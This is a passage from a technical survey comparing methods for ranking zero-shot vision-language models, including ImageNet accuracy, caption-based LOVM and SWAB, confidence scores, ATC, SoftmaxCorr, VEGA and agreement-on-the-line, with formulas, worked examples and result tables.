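In an invented example, the class "stop sign" matches the concepts "street sign" (similarity 0.8) and "traffic light" (0.6). Model A gets 90% and 50% on these concepts, and model B gets 70% and 80%. Then p is 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02 for A and 0.56 + 0.48 = 1.04 for B, so B looks slightly better for this class. If p averages 1.10 for A and 1.00 for B over all the target classes, the final scores are 1.044 for A and 1.028 for B, so A ranks higher.

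The method chooses a model separately for each class. Each chosen model gives the probability of its own class, and the method predicts the class with the highest probability. The 66.2% therefore comes from a mixture of models, which may take several times as much compute to run as the single model it is compared with. When Tan and colleagues combined three models per class, their method reached 66.4% and the three models with the highest ImageNet accuracy reached 65.0%, so combining the top three on ImageNet gives about a third of the original gain.

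The weight of 0.7 also gave the best average of the five tried on the same 17 tasks. The other four averaged between 65.7% and 66.0%, so a fairer estimate of the gain is between 1.4 and 1.9 points.

The concept pictures also limit the method, because they all come from ImageNet and its offshoots. The scores reflect which objects a model recognises in photographs, sketches and cartoons, so the method handles new class names better than new kinds of picture. For example, matching "forest" to the nearest concept cannot show how well a model recognises a forest in a satellite image.

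### Choosing from the class names alone

Earlier work tried to choose a model before the user had collected any images. In *LOVM*, Zohar, Huang and colleagues (2023) called this task language-only vision model selection. The user supplies a description of the task and a list of class names, and a program ranks the models. *LOVM* tests such programs against the measured accuracy of 35 OpenCLIP models on 23 datasets, including satellite images, retina scans, digits, traffic signs and ImageNet.

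The paper's own method uses captions in place of images. GPT-3.5 is told to write 50 long, confusing captions for each class. The model's text encoder embeds each caption, which is then assigned to the closest class name, just as an image would be. The caption score is the share of captions classified correctly. A second group of scores measures how tightly the captions of each class cluster and how far apart the classes lie. A linear formula, fitted on the other datasets where the models' true accuracy is known, predicts accuracy from these scores. It can also use ImageNet accuracy as an input.

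The table gives the results for overall accuracy. Top-five recall is the share of the true best five models that appear in the predicted best five. Kendall's tau here covers only the five selected models, so it can't be compared with the values for whole rankings in earlier sections. The last column is the average error in the predicted accuracy.

| Scores used | Top-five recall | Kendall's tau | Error, in points |
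|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.452 | 0.177 | 22.0 |
| Captions | 0.226 | 0.058 | 17.6 |
| Clustering | 0.252 | −0.014 | 14.3 |
| ImageNet accuracy and captions | 0.461 | 0.223 | 17.6 |
| All three | 0.461 | 0.223 | 14.1 |

Captions alone rank the models much worse than ImageNet accuracy does. Adding them to ImageNet accuracy raises recall by only 0.009, from 52 correct places to 53 out of 115 (five for each of 23 datasets). When Zohar and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy averaged over classes instead, the best combination filled 62 places correctly and ImageNet accuracy filled 58.

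The text scores improve the last column much more. Class names indicate a good deal about how hard a task is, since telling apart 196 types of car is harder than telling a cat from a truck. A task's difficulty is mostly the same for all the models, so knowing it helps to predict how well a model will do but hardly helps to choose one.

Tan and colleagues later tried the combined method, called ModelGPT, on their own benchmark. On seven of the nine tasks in the first table, it had the same accuracy as the ImageNet baseline, presumably because it chose the same model. It did worse on the other two, including handwritten digits, where it scored 56.5%, 23 points below the baseline.

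### Correcting for the gap between text and images

The results are weak partly because a caption is a poor substitute for a picture inside a CLIP model. Image and text embeddings form two separate clusters, a separation called the modality gap, so a caption about a cat may lie closer to a caption about a dog than to a photograph of a cat. *Bridge the Modality and Capability Gaps in Vision-Language Model Selection* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called SWAB that tries to correct for this gap.

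SWAB starts from datasets that already have labelled images. For each class there, it computes the average difference between the image embeddings and the embedding of the class name. It then estimates the same difference for each target class as a weighted average, in which classes with similar names count most:

ĝⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the measured difference for known class i, and the weights wᵢⱼ for target class j add up to 1. The weights come from optimal transport, a technique for moving a fixed amount of material between two sets of places over the shortest total distance, where the distance is greater the less two class names resemble each other. Adding ĝⱼ to the caption embeddings for class j moves them towards the expected position of that class's image embeddings. The correction has to vary by class because, on ImageNet, the differences for individual images had an average cosine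 similarity of 0.85 with the mean for their class, but only 0.68 with the mean for the whole dataset.

SWAB also ranks the models on every known class and averages these ranks with the same weights, so classes that resemble the target's count more. The final ranking gives equal weight to the captions and to this average.

Yi and colleagues tested SWAB on the 23 datasets with 43 models, adding BLIP and a few others to the earlier 35. SWAB's top-five recall was 0.504, against 0.443 for ImageNet accuracy and 0.446 for ModelGPT, and its tau was 0.318, against 0.267 and 0.270. The improvement is real but modest, with SWAB correctly filling 58 of the 115 top-five places and ImageNet accuracy 51. These averages cover all 43 models, so they don't show whether SWAB ranks BLIP correctly.

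When SWAB used only captions, correcting them raised recall from 0.216 to 0.371, which was still lower than with ImageNet accuracy alone.

Yi and colleagues argue that no single ranking can serve every task, because the gap between a model's best and worst rank across the datasets averages 38.86 places out of a possible 42. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model's gap depends on only two datasets, and one odd dataset at each end is enough to make it wide. If the 43 models were ranked at random on each of 23 datasets, the average gap would be about 39.3. Yet the real rankings are clearly not random, since choosing by ImageNet accuracy finds the best models about four times as often as chance would.

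*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026), a study of CLIP's design, left out seven of these 23 datasets because zero-shot models are known to do no better on them than random guessing. The seven include tissue slides, retina scans, facial expressions, and tasks that involve counting objects or judging distances. If all the models are guessing, their order is noise, and no method could predict it. The benchmark therefore understates how well both the ImageNet baseline and the competing methods do on tasks where the choice of model matters.

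### Generating images of the target classes

If captions are poor substitutes for pictures, a program can generate pictures instead. Robbins, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Will It Zero-Shot?*, had GPT-4o write varied captions for each class and an image generator turn them into 20 pictures. They then scored how cleanly a model separates these pictures. Their consistency score for a picture of class i is

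s = minⱼ cos(I − Īⱼ, Tᵢ − Tⱼ)

where I is the embedding of the picture, Īⱼ the average embedding of the pictures of a rival class j, and Tᵢ and Tⱼ the embeddings of the two names. If the step from the rival's pictures to this one points the same way as the step from the rival's name to the right name, the cosine is high. The minimum picks out the most confusing rival. A second score compares each picture's distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest rival, and a compound score adds the two.

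Robbins and colleagues have a different aim from LOVM. They predict which classes a given model will recognise well, so that someone who already has a model can judge whether it will work. The table gives Spearman's rho between each score and the true per-class accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. The last column uses the simplest measure, the share of generated images that CLIP classifies correctly.

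| Dataset | Captions, compound score | Generated pictures, compound score | Generated pictures, plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Cars | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Aircraft | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Food | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| ObjectNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Flowers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
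| Pets | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Satellite images | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Generated pictures do better than captions on eight of the ten datasets, and the average rho rises from 0.33 to 0.53. The compound score adds little, since plain accuracy on the same pictures averages 0.51 and does better than the compound score on five datasets, worse on four and equally well on one.

Generated pictures give misleading accuracy estimates when they don't resemble the real ones. In the aircraft dataset, the generator drew the Tornado, a fighter jet, as a storm, so the predicted accuracy was low although CLIP recognises the real aircraft very well. For apple pie the predicted accuracy was too high, because the generated pies were easy to recognise while many of the real photographs show pastries on a plate or barely show the pie. On ObjectNet, where a rocking chair may lie on its side on a bed, a typical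 picture of the class is a poor guide to the real photographs. Users can catch some of these errors by looking at the generated pictures, as Robbins and colleagues suggest, but only if they know what their own images will look like.

If the method were used to choose between models, it might favour those trained on the same collection as the image generator, such as LAION, because the generated pictures could be unusually easy for them to classify. Nobody in this line of work seems to have tested this. VEGA, a method for ranking models, avoids the problem by using the user's own unlabelled images.

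### The geometry of the embeddings

Another approach ignores the task and looks at how a model arranges its embeddings. Char and colleagues trained CLIP models with five sizes of image encoder and six sizes of text encoder on CC12M, a set of about 11 million captioned web images in their copy. They measured two properties on 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO:

alignment = average of ‖f(x) − g(t)‖² over matching pairs

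image uniformity = ln( average of exp(−2‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²) over pairs of images )

where f(x) and g(t) are the embeddings of an image and a text, scaled to length 1. Alignment is low when pictures lie close to their own captions. Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.3, for instance, have a squared distance of 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Uniformity is low when the images spread out widely. It would be 0 if every image had the same embedding and −4 if every pair were at right angles.

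Across 38 models, uniformity alone explained 49% of the variance in average zero-shot accuracy over 30 tasks, and alignment alone explained 15%. Together they explained 85%, or 90% when Char and colleagues measured them on Flickr30k instead of COCO. The combined figures were 81% and 88% when they predicted each model's accuracy from a line fitted to the other models. Removing COCO and Flickr30k from the 30 tasks hardly changed these results.

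The two properties work together because there is a trade-off between them. A larger text encoder spread the images out more but moved them away from their captions. Beyond a certain size, the second effect outweighed the first and accuracy fell, even as the model fitted its training data better. The total number of parameters explained only 34% of the variance in the 30 basic models.

The 85% result is less useful than it looks for choosing a finished model. All 38 models learned from the same images, whereas much of the difficulty in choosing among public models comes from differences in their training data. The formula also predicts an average over many tasks, so, like ImageNet accuracy, it ranks models in one order for every task and cannot show which is better at recognizing cars. Char and colleagues compare combinations of geometric measures with each other but not with ImageNet accuracy,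 so it is unknown whether the formula would choose better. They caution that the relationship may not hold for larger models or other training data. The formula looks most useful to developers who are training a family of models and want an easy check that needs captions but no class labels.

### The case for ImageNet

The strongest evidence for using ImageNet accuracy to choose a model comes from classifiers trained separately for each dataset. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the size of ImageNet but as different from it as possible. They trained well-known network designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the comparison covers six learning algorithms, and each improved on the previous one by a similar amount on both datasets.

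In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019), Kornblith et al. tested whether networks trained on ImageNet keep the same accuracy ranking when adapted to other tasks. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new tasks was 0.99 when they trained only a new final layer on fixed features, and 0.96 when they retrained the whole network. But on two small datasets of closely related classes, pretraining on ImageNet helped little.

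Most datasets in such comparisons come from web searches, like ImageNet. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models on six datasets collected to solve practical problems, with images from sources such as satellites and wildlife cameras. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%, but on several of the datasets, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better. The ImageNet ranking therefore seems to hold up better when the classes change than when the way the images were collected changes.

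These studies mainly concern models that learn the new task from labelled examples. Salaudeen and Hardt's *ImageNot* in effect ranks network designs, because each network is trained from scratch on the new data. A zero-shot classifier instead relies on what it learned from its original training images. Choosing between OpenAI's CLIP and a LAION model therefore means choosing between two training sets as well as two networks, and nothing in *ImageNot* implies that ImageNet accuracy can rank the training sets.

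The evidence in favour of ImageNet is more modest for zero-shot models. Robbins and colleagues report the accuracy of CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA on their ten datasets. SigLIP comes first on all ten, and CLIP is ahead of FLAVA on nine and tied on one. On ImageNet, SigLIP scores 79%, CLIP 62% and FLAVA 55%, so choosing the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy would have given the best result every time. The large gaps make this an easy case, but many real choices are between an old model and a much stronger new one.

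The other argument is that no obvious alternative does better. When Yi and colleagues ranked the models by their average rank over the classes of the other labelled datasets, top-five recall was 0.443, the same as for ImageNet, and tau was slightly lower (0.246 against 0.267). Adding many more datasets did not help unless the researchers also gave more weight to classes that resembled the target's.

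### Models built for one field

All these comparisons assume that the pool contains a model suited to the task. The 49 in Tan and colleagues' pool are general-purpose models trained on broad web collections such as LAION and DataComp. That may be why neither way of choosing did much better than chance on tissue slides.

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026), a paper on measuring how uncertain a classifier is, describes BiomedCLIP as a CLIP-type model trained on 15 million figures and captions from more than 4.4 million scientific articles. Its text encoder comes from a model specialised in biomedical language. The paper reports that BiomedCLIP led earlier models on several biomedical tasks and beat one designed for radiology at detecting pneumonia.

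BiomedCLIP was trained on figures from scientific articles, which contain few ImageNet subjects such as ostriches or fire engines, so it would probably rank low on ImageNet and the ImageNet baseline would discard it. Tan and colleagues' method could make the same mistake, because its concept pictures also come from ImageNet and its variants. LOVM's captions might do better, since a biomedical text encoder should separate descriptions of tissue types well, but most of its formula's success also comes from ImageNet accuracy. For a specialised field, checking a model's training data is likely to matter more than a few points of ImageNet accuracy.

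## Can unlabelled target images rank the models?

Unlabelled target images can rank the models, at least when they show ImageNet's classes in new styles or settings. You can run every candidate model on the images and score its predictions, for example by how confident they are. In the largest test, with 173 supervised and 89 zero-shot classifiers, the two best scores had average rank correlations of 0.949 and 0.942 with true accuracy, compared with 0.627 for ImageNet accuracy. It is less clear how much such scores help when choosing only among zero-shot classifiers.

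### Confidence

The simplest score is mean top confidence, which is the highest probability the model gives to any class for an image, averaged over all the images. It works to some extent because classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right.

Top confidence depends only on the highest probability. Suppose a model gives one photograph 0.50 for "cat", 0.45 for "fox" and 0.05 for "sofa", and gives another photograph 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Top confidence is 0.50 for both, although the model came close to answering "fox" for the first. The gap between the top two probabilities is 0.05 for the first photograph and 0.25 for the second. Averaging this gap over all the images gives a second score.

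Both scores depend on the model's temperature, which has no effect on accuracy. For the earlier photograph of a cat on a sofa, raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.07 shrinks the gap between "cat" and "fox" from about 90 points to 18. Ranking models by confidence therefore partly ranks them by their temperature at the end of training.

### A threshold set on ImageNet

Labelled images can put every model's confidence on the same scale. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does this in two steps. With ImageNet validation as the labelled set, the user first finds the threshold t for which

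share of ImageNet images with s(x) < t = error rate on ImageNet

where s(x) is the model's confidence on image x. The estimate for the target images is then

estimated target error = share of target images with s(x) < t

Garg and colleagues tried both top confidence and negative entropy (Σ p log p) as s(x). Negative entropy is highest when all the probability is on one class. The number of images below the threshold has to match the number of errors, but those images need not be the ones the model gets wrong.

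In this invented example, mean confidence and ImageNet accuracy both favour model A, but ATC favours model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 70% | 64% |
| Mean top confidence on the target images | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Threshold that leaves the right share of ImageNet images below it | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Target images below the threshold | 42% | 38% |
| Estimated target accuracy | 58% | 62% |

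Model A is more confident in general, so its threshold is higher, and more of the target images fall below it.

With two classes, the top confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−d/τ)), where d is the difference between the two similarities. Changing the temperature τ changes every confidence but not the order of the images, so the same images stay below the threshold. With more classes, the order can change a little.

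But the threshold depends on the list of classes. If "fox" is not an option, the cat photograph's top confidence at a temperature of 0.01 rises from 95.2% to 99.97%. A threshold computed with ImageNet's 1,000 class names will therefore probably be too low for a task with ten. ATC is best suited to new pictures of the same classes, because the user can then compute the threshold with the target's exact class names.

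Garg and colleagues report that ATC's accuracy estimates were two to four times closer to the true accuracy than those of earlier methods. However, they estimated one model's accuracy on many test sets rather than ranking many models on one test set. They also proved that no method can work for every kind of shift.

### SoftmaxCorr

A model can be very confident because it gives almost every image the same label. SoftmaxCorr, by Tu and colleagues, also measures how the predictions spread over the classes, so such a model gets a lower score.

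Let P be a table with one row for each of the N target images and one column for each class, filled with the model's probabilities. The method multiplies this table by itself to get a class-by-class matrix:

C = PᵀP / N

The entry in row i and column j is the average, over all images, of the probability of class i times the probability of class j. The entries sum to 1. If the model puts all its probability on one class for every image, the entries off the diagonal are zero. If it often splits its probability between cat and fox, the cat-fox entry is large.

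An ideal model would be certain about every image and predict each class as often as it occurs. Its matrix would have the class frequencies on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Tu and colleagues call this the reference matrix R, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two matrices:

SoftmaxCorr = Σ Cᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ / (‖C‖ · ‖R‖)

where ‖C‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

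Suppose half the target images show cats and half show dogs, so both diagonal entries of R are 0.5. The "spread" model gives half the images 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and the other half 0.1 for cat and 0.9 for dog. The "stuck" model gives every image 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog.

| | Spread model | Stuck model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean top confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C, cat-cat entry | 0.41 | 0.81 |
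| C, dog-dog entry | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| C, each of the two cat-dog entries | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Σ Cᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| ‖C‖ | 0.594 | 0.820 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.98 | 0.71 |

With ‖R‖ = 0.707, the spread model scores 0.41/(0.594 × 0.707) = 0.98 and the stuck model 0.41/(0.820 × 0.707) = 0.71. The two models have the same mean confidence, although the stuck model can get at most half the images right. But the spread model would also score 0.98 if it labelled every cat a dog and every dog a cat, since the calculation does not compare the predictions with the images.

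The scores depend on the class frequencies. If 90% of the images showed cats, R would have 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal. The stuck model would then score 0.98 and the spread model 0.76. That order is right, because the stuck model would be correct on 90% of the images and the spread model on at most 60%.

Users with unlabelled images don't know the class frequencies, so Tu and colleagues estimate them by averaging a strong zero-shot classifier's probabilities over the target images. They use ViT-bigG/14-CLIPA. On ObjectNet, where some classes have many more images than others, SoftmaxCorr still predicted accuracy when they used a less accurate ViT-H/14 instead, and predicted it better when they used the true frequencies. Someone who can run ViT-bigG/14-CLIPA could classify the images with it, so SoftmaxCorr is more useful for finding a smaller model that does nearly as well, or for checking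 whether another model might do better.

### Results on shifted versions of ImageNet

The table gives Spearman's rho between each score and true accuracy for all 262 models. Tu and colleagues used top confidence for ATC's s(x).

| Test set | Top confidence | Top-two gap | ATC | SoftmaxCorr | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.711 | 0.796 | 0.994 | 0.921 | 0.954 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.756 | 0.805 | 0.830 | 0.964 | 0.593 |
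| ImageNet-R | 0.829 | 0.902 | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.452 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.862 | 0.887 | 0.981 | 0.935 | 0.505 |
| ObjectNet | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.961 | 0.963 | 0.619 |
| ImageNet with heavy blur | 0.816 | 0.844 | 0.937 | 0.961 | 0.637 |
| Average | 0.810 | 0.857 | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.627 |

Even plain top confidence ranks the models better than ImageNet accuracy does on every set except ImageNet-V2, where supervised and zero-shot models follow nearly the same trend. The top-two gap ranks them better than top confidence on all six sets, but by at most 0.085.

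ATC and SoftmaxCorr rank the models almost equally well, although only ATC uses ImageNet's labels. So ImageNet validation is still useful for comparing different kinds of model if it is used to set the scale of each model's confidence instead of to rank the models directly. On weighted Kendall's tau, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, ATC averages 0.916 and SoftmaxCorr 0.885. ATC's lead comes entirely from ImageNet-V2, where it scores 0.961 and SoftmaxCorr 0.758. Over the other five sets, ATC averages 0.907 and SoftmaxCorr 0.911. SoftmaxCorr was more stable beyond the ImageNet family, for instance on heavily noised CIFAR-10 images.

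On ImageNet-R, the full SoftmaxCorr score had a rho of 0.951, higher than either of its parts alone. The sum of the diagonal, which measures only certainty, had 0.851, and the distance between the diagonal and the estimated class frequencies, which measures only spread, had 0.743. Tu and colleagues also tried treating ViT-bigG/14-CLIPA's predictions as labels and counting how often each model disagreed with them. This gave a rho of 0.746 on ImageNet-R but 0.021 on ObjectNet, so the strong model is much more useful for estimating class frequencies than for labelling individual images.

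The number of images needed seems to depend on the number of classes. On ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes, a random 1% sample (300 images) gave a rho of 0.913 and a 5% sample gave 0.949, almost the full result. On ImageNet-V2, which has 1,000 classes, samples of 500 and 1,000 images gave 0.791 and 0.817, well below the 0.921 for all 10,000. A sample with fewer images than classes leaves some classes empty, which makes the spread of predictions hard to judge.

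ATC's fixed threshold comes from the original data, so it may work less well on shifted images. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) reports that CLIP can recognise shifted images as well as ordinary ones while ViLU, a method for judging how far to trust each of CLIP's answers, gets much worse. The paper attributes this to ViLU's reliance on representations from the original data. But ATC only has to estimate roughly how many answers are wrong, not which ones, and it ranked the models well on ImageNet-R, one of the sets on which ViLU had trouble.

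The main weakness of this evidence is that the correlations are for all 262 models together. Much of SoftmaxCorr's advantage over ImageNet accuracy could come from ranking supervised and zero-shot models correctly against each other. Among the vision-language models in the 75-model study, ImageNet accuracy had a rho of at least 0.915 on all five shifted sets, about as high as SoftmaxCorr's for all 262 models. Someone who has already decided to use a zero-shot classifier, and whose images show ImageNet classes, may therefore gain little from SoftmaxCorr.

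### VEGA: comparing the layout of images and names

Unlabelled images may help more when the task's classes differ from ImageNet's, because ImageNet accuracy is a weaker guide there. For this case, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed VEGA (visual-textual graph alignment) in *Learning to Rank Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Downstream Tasks*. This score uses only the target images and the class names, and relies on models like CLIP placing both in the same space. If a model suits the task, images should lie close to their class names, and the classes should be arranged in the same way among the images as among the names.

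The program assigns each image to the class with the most similar name, as in ordinary zero-shot classification. It then computes two scores and adds them:

node score = average over images of maxₖ [ exp(cₖ/0.05) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/0.05) ]

edge score = ½ + ½ · correlation(distances between names, distances between image groups)

where cₖ is the cosine similarity between the image and class name k. For the image groups, VEGA uses the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows as the centres of two groups move apart relative to how widely each group is scattered. For the names, the paper's introduction describes a cosine distance but its formula gives a cosine similarity. Only a distance makes sense here, since otherwise a good match would lower the score.

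Suppose the names "cat" and "dog" are 0.2 apart, "cat" and "truck" 0.6, and "dog" and "truck" 0.5. If one model's image groups for the same pairs are 1, 6 and 5 apart, the correlation is 0.999 and the edge score is almost 1. If another model's groups are 4, 5 and 3 apart, the correlation is 0.24 and the edge score is 0.62. The second model places dogs closer to trucks than to cats, which suggests it is sorting the images badly.

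Ding and colleagues tested VEGA on ten tasks: small photographs in 100 classes, pets, flowers, house numbers, traffic signs, textures, scenes, countries, handwritten digits and facial expressions. The three pools of candidates were 31 CLIP models from OpenCLIP, 17 models trained by ten methods (including SigLIP, ALIGN and MetaCLIP), and the 100 combinations of ten CLIP models with ten prompt templates. Kendall's tau here covers the whole ranking, and the accuracies are averages over the ten tasks.

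| Candidates | Tau, top confidence | Tau, VEGA | Accuracy of top confidence's choice | Accuracy of VEGA's choice | Accuracy of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 CLIP models | 0.55 | 0.62 | 62% | 62% | 66% |
| 17 models, ten training methods | 0.52 | 0.64 | 63% | 67% | 67% |
| 100 pairs of model and template | 0.48 | 0.56 | 55% | 58% | 63% |

Among the CLIP models, VEGA ranks the whole pool better than top confidence does, but the model it chooses is no better. On six of the ten tasks, its choice matched the best model's accuracy to the nearest percentage point. About half of its average shortfall from the best model comes from handwritten digits, where its choice scored 58% and the best model scored 76%. LOVM's caption score, which uses no images, chose a model that scored 73% on that task, although it ranked the models much worse than VEGA overall.

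Other plausible label-free scores did badly. One measures how well a model can tell which way up an image is, and its tau was 0.03. Another measures how densely the images cluster around their neighbours, and its tau was −0.35, so it tended to rank better models lower.

Most of VEGA's improvement over top confidence comes from changing the temperature. The node score is mean top confidence with a temperature of 0.05 for every model. Ding and colleagues' formula for their confidence baseline has no temperature, which is the same as setting it to 1. At that setting, the cat photograph gets 35% for "cat", 33% for "fox" and 32% for "sofa". At 0.05, "cat" gets 57%. The node score alone reached a tau of 0.60 on the CLIP models, so comparing the layouts added only 0.02. It added more in the mixed pool of 17 models, where tau rose from 0.56 to 0.64. VEGA's results were stable at temperatures between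 0.005 and 0.5, so the exact value matters little.

The paper's biggest omission is ImageNet accuracy. Ding and colleagues call it a strong baseline but leave it out because computing it requires the labelled ImageNet dataset, which they say users often lack. However, developers routinely publish their models' ImageNet accuracies, so users can look them up without the dataset.

Label-free scores can be roughly compared with ImageNet accuracy through LOVM's benchmark, from which Ding and colleagues took their CLIP models. On that benchmark's 23 datasets, ranking by ImageNet accuracy recovered 45% of the true top five models, and ranking by LOVM's caption score recovered 23%. On Ding and colleagues' ten tasks, VEGA recovered 64%, top confidence 56% and the caption score 24%. The caption score did about equally well on both, which suggests that the ten tasks were not much easier, so VEGA, and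 perhaps top confidence, would plausibly beat ImageNet accuracy. But the models and datasets differ, and a direct test would be simple.

The 17 models are easier to rank than they seem because they include BiomedCLIP, QuiltNet and BioCLIP, which learned from biomedical figures, tissue slides and images of living things. These models are likely to do badly on street signs or house numbers, so any sensible score should rank them low. None of the ten tasks is medical, so the experiment doesn't show whether VEGA would choose BiomedCLIP for tissue slides, where selecting by ImageNet accuracy would probably rule it out.

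Neither of these pools includes BLIP. VEGA could score BLIP's contrastive mode, which embeds images and names separately, but not its image-text matching mode, which processes each image together with each name and so produces no separate name embeddings to compare.

Most newer ranking methods use labels again. Tan and colleagues' 2025 method tests each model on labelled pictures of thousands of concepts, and Mohammad and Younis start from 100 labelled images, which they edit to mislead the models.

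### Agreement between models

Another way to use unlabelled images is to compare the models with one another. Two models' agreement is the share of images they assign to the same class, which can be measured without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) plotted the agreement of pairs of models on an in-distribution test set against their agreement on a shifted one, using the probit scale. When the models' accuracies on the two sets fell on a straight line, the agreements did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. The agreements scattered when the accuracies did, as on the Camelyon17 tissue images.

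This makes it possible to find the accuracy trend without target labels. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 80% of ImageNet images and 63% of target images, and another pair on 70% and 51%. On the probit scale, these points give a line with a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about -0.5. A model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet is at 0.67 on this scale, so the line puts its target accuracy at about 0.17, or 57%. Baek and colleagues call this method ALine-S.

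The ImageNet test in "Agreement-on-the-Line" used 50 supervised models and ImageNet-V2. On a probit scale, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, and the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet, the two lines predict 62.9% and 64.9% on ImageNet-V2. The two-point difference is close to the method's average error of 2.1 points. ATC had a lower error on this set, 1.1 points, but ALine-D, the more elaborate version of the agreement method, had a lower error than ATC on eight of ten test sets.

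ALine-S ranks the models in the same order as ImageNet accuracy, because it predicts every model's target accuracy from its ImageNet accuracy using the same rising line. It is still useful as a check on the ImageNet baseline. If the agreements between models lie on a line, the accuracies probably do too, and choosing the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy is reasonable.

ALine-D can change the order because it also uses each pair's agreement on the target images. For models h and h′, it assumes that

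½[Φ⁻¹(acc₂(h)) + Φ⁻¹(acc₂(h′))] = Φ⁻¹(agr₂) + a · ( ½[Φ⁻¹(acc₁(h)) + Φ⁻¹(acc₁(h′))] − Φ⁻¹(agr₁) )

where acc₁ and agr₁ are accuracy and agreement on ImageNet, acc₂ and agr₂ are the same on the target, and a is the slope of the agreement line. Everything on the right is measurable without target labels. Each pair gives one equation, and with at least three models the program can solve for the unknown target accuracies. A model that agrees with the others on the target more than its ImageNet results suggest gets a higher estimate.

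This works only if models make different enough mistakes. Models that are too alike still agree on shifted images when they are wrong, so the agreement line is too high. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) showed this by training many final layers on the frozen features of one CLIP model and testing the resulting classifiers on distorted CIFAR-10 images. When the layers started from different random weights, ALine-D's estimates were off by 15% of the true accuracy on average. When the layers differed only in the order or selection of their training images, the estimates were off by 36% to 37%.

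The check on the line can also be hard to interpret, because an R² that many people would consider good can come with large errors. For ImageNet photographs with three kinds of noise and one kind of blur, the agreements had an R² of 0.87 to 0.89, but estimates from ALine-S were off by 47% to 72% of the true accuracy, compared with only 13% to 17% for ATC. The study trusted the method only when R² was above 0.95.

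These classifiers had trained on labelled images from the task. According to the same study, agreement does not reliably predict accuracy when the models are different pretrained checkpoints used zero-shot. That evidence comes from checkpoints of OLMo-7B, a language model, so it is only indirect evidence about CLIP. The study also notes that vision models pretrained on different data can follow different accuracy trends, in which case no single line fits them all.

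Shi and colleagues ran the most direct test on vision-language models, including both agreement methods in their study of 75 models. The table gives the average error in predicting accuracy for the 39 vision-language models alone, where 0.05 would be five percentage points on an accuracy scale. Average confidence was calculated after temperature adjustment. The ImageNet column has an advantage because its line was fitted to models with known accuracy on the shifted sets.

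| Shifted test set | ImageNet accuracy | Average confidence | ALine-S | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.070 | 0.151 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.250 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.064 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.127 | 0.217 | 0.080 | 0.296 |
| ObjectNet | 0.052 | 0.088 | 0.153 | 0.260 |

Of the two agreement methods, only ALine-D could improve on the ImageNet ranking, but it has the largest error on every set. Combining supervised and vision-language models does not solve the problem, since ALine-D's error on ImageNet-A rises to 0.409. Average confidence, which needs no labelled target images, does better than ImageNet accuracy on sketches and renditions but worse on the other three sets.

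This test may underestimate how well agreement works. Shi and colleagues rescaled the accuracies linearly instead of using the probit scale on which Baek and colleagues found the matching lines. For supervised models on ImageNet-V2, their ALine-D error was 8.3 points, about four times the 2.1 points in the original study, so their version of the method was probably weaker. Some of their vision-language models are also near-duplicates that agree on almost everything, right or wrong, which would raise the agreement line as the similar final layers did. Most public CLIP models also learned from one of a few image collections, so even a pool without duplicates may not be varied enough for agreement to work.

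## When do label-free rankings fail, and what do a few labels add?

Label-free rankings fail when a model's confidence no longer indicates whether it is right, and unlabelled images alone can't reveal this. In one test on tumour slides, two label-free methods chose models 11 and 13 points less accurate than the best one, while 50 labelled slides were enough to choose a model within about half a point of the best. Telling apart two nearly tied models takes many more labels, about 1,900 for a typical two-point gap, but choosing the wrong one loses little accuracy.

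### What unlabelled images can't show

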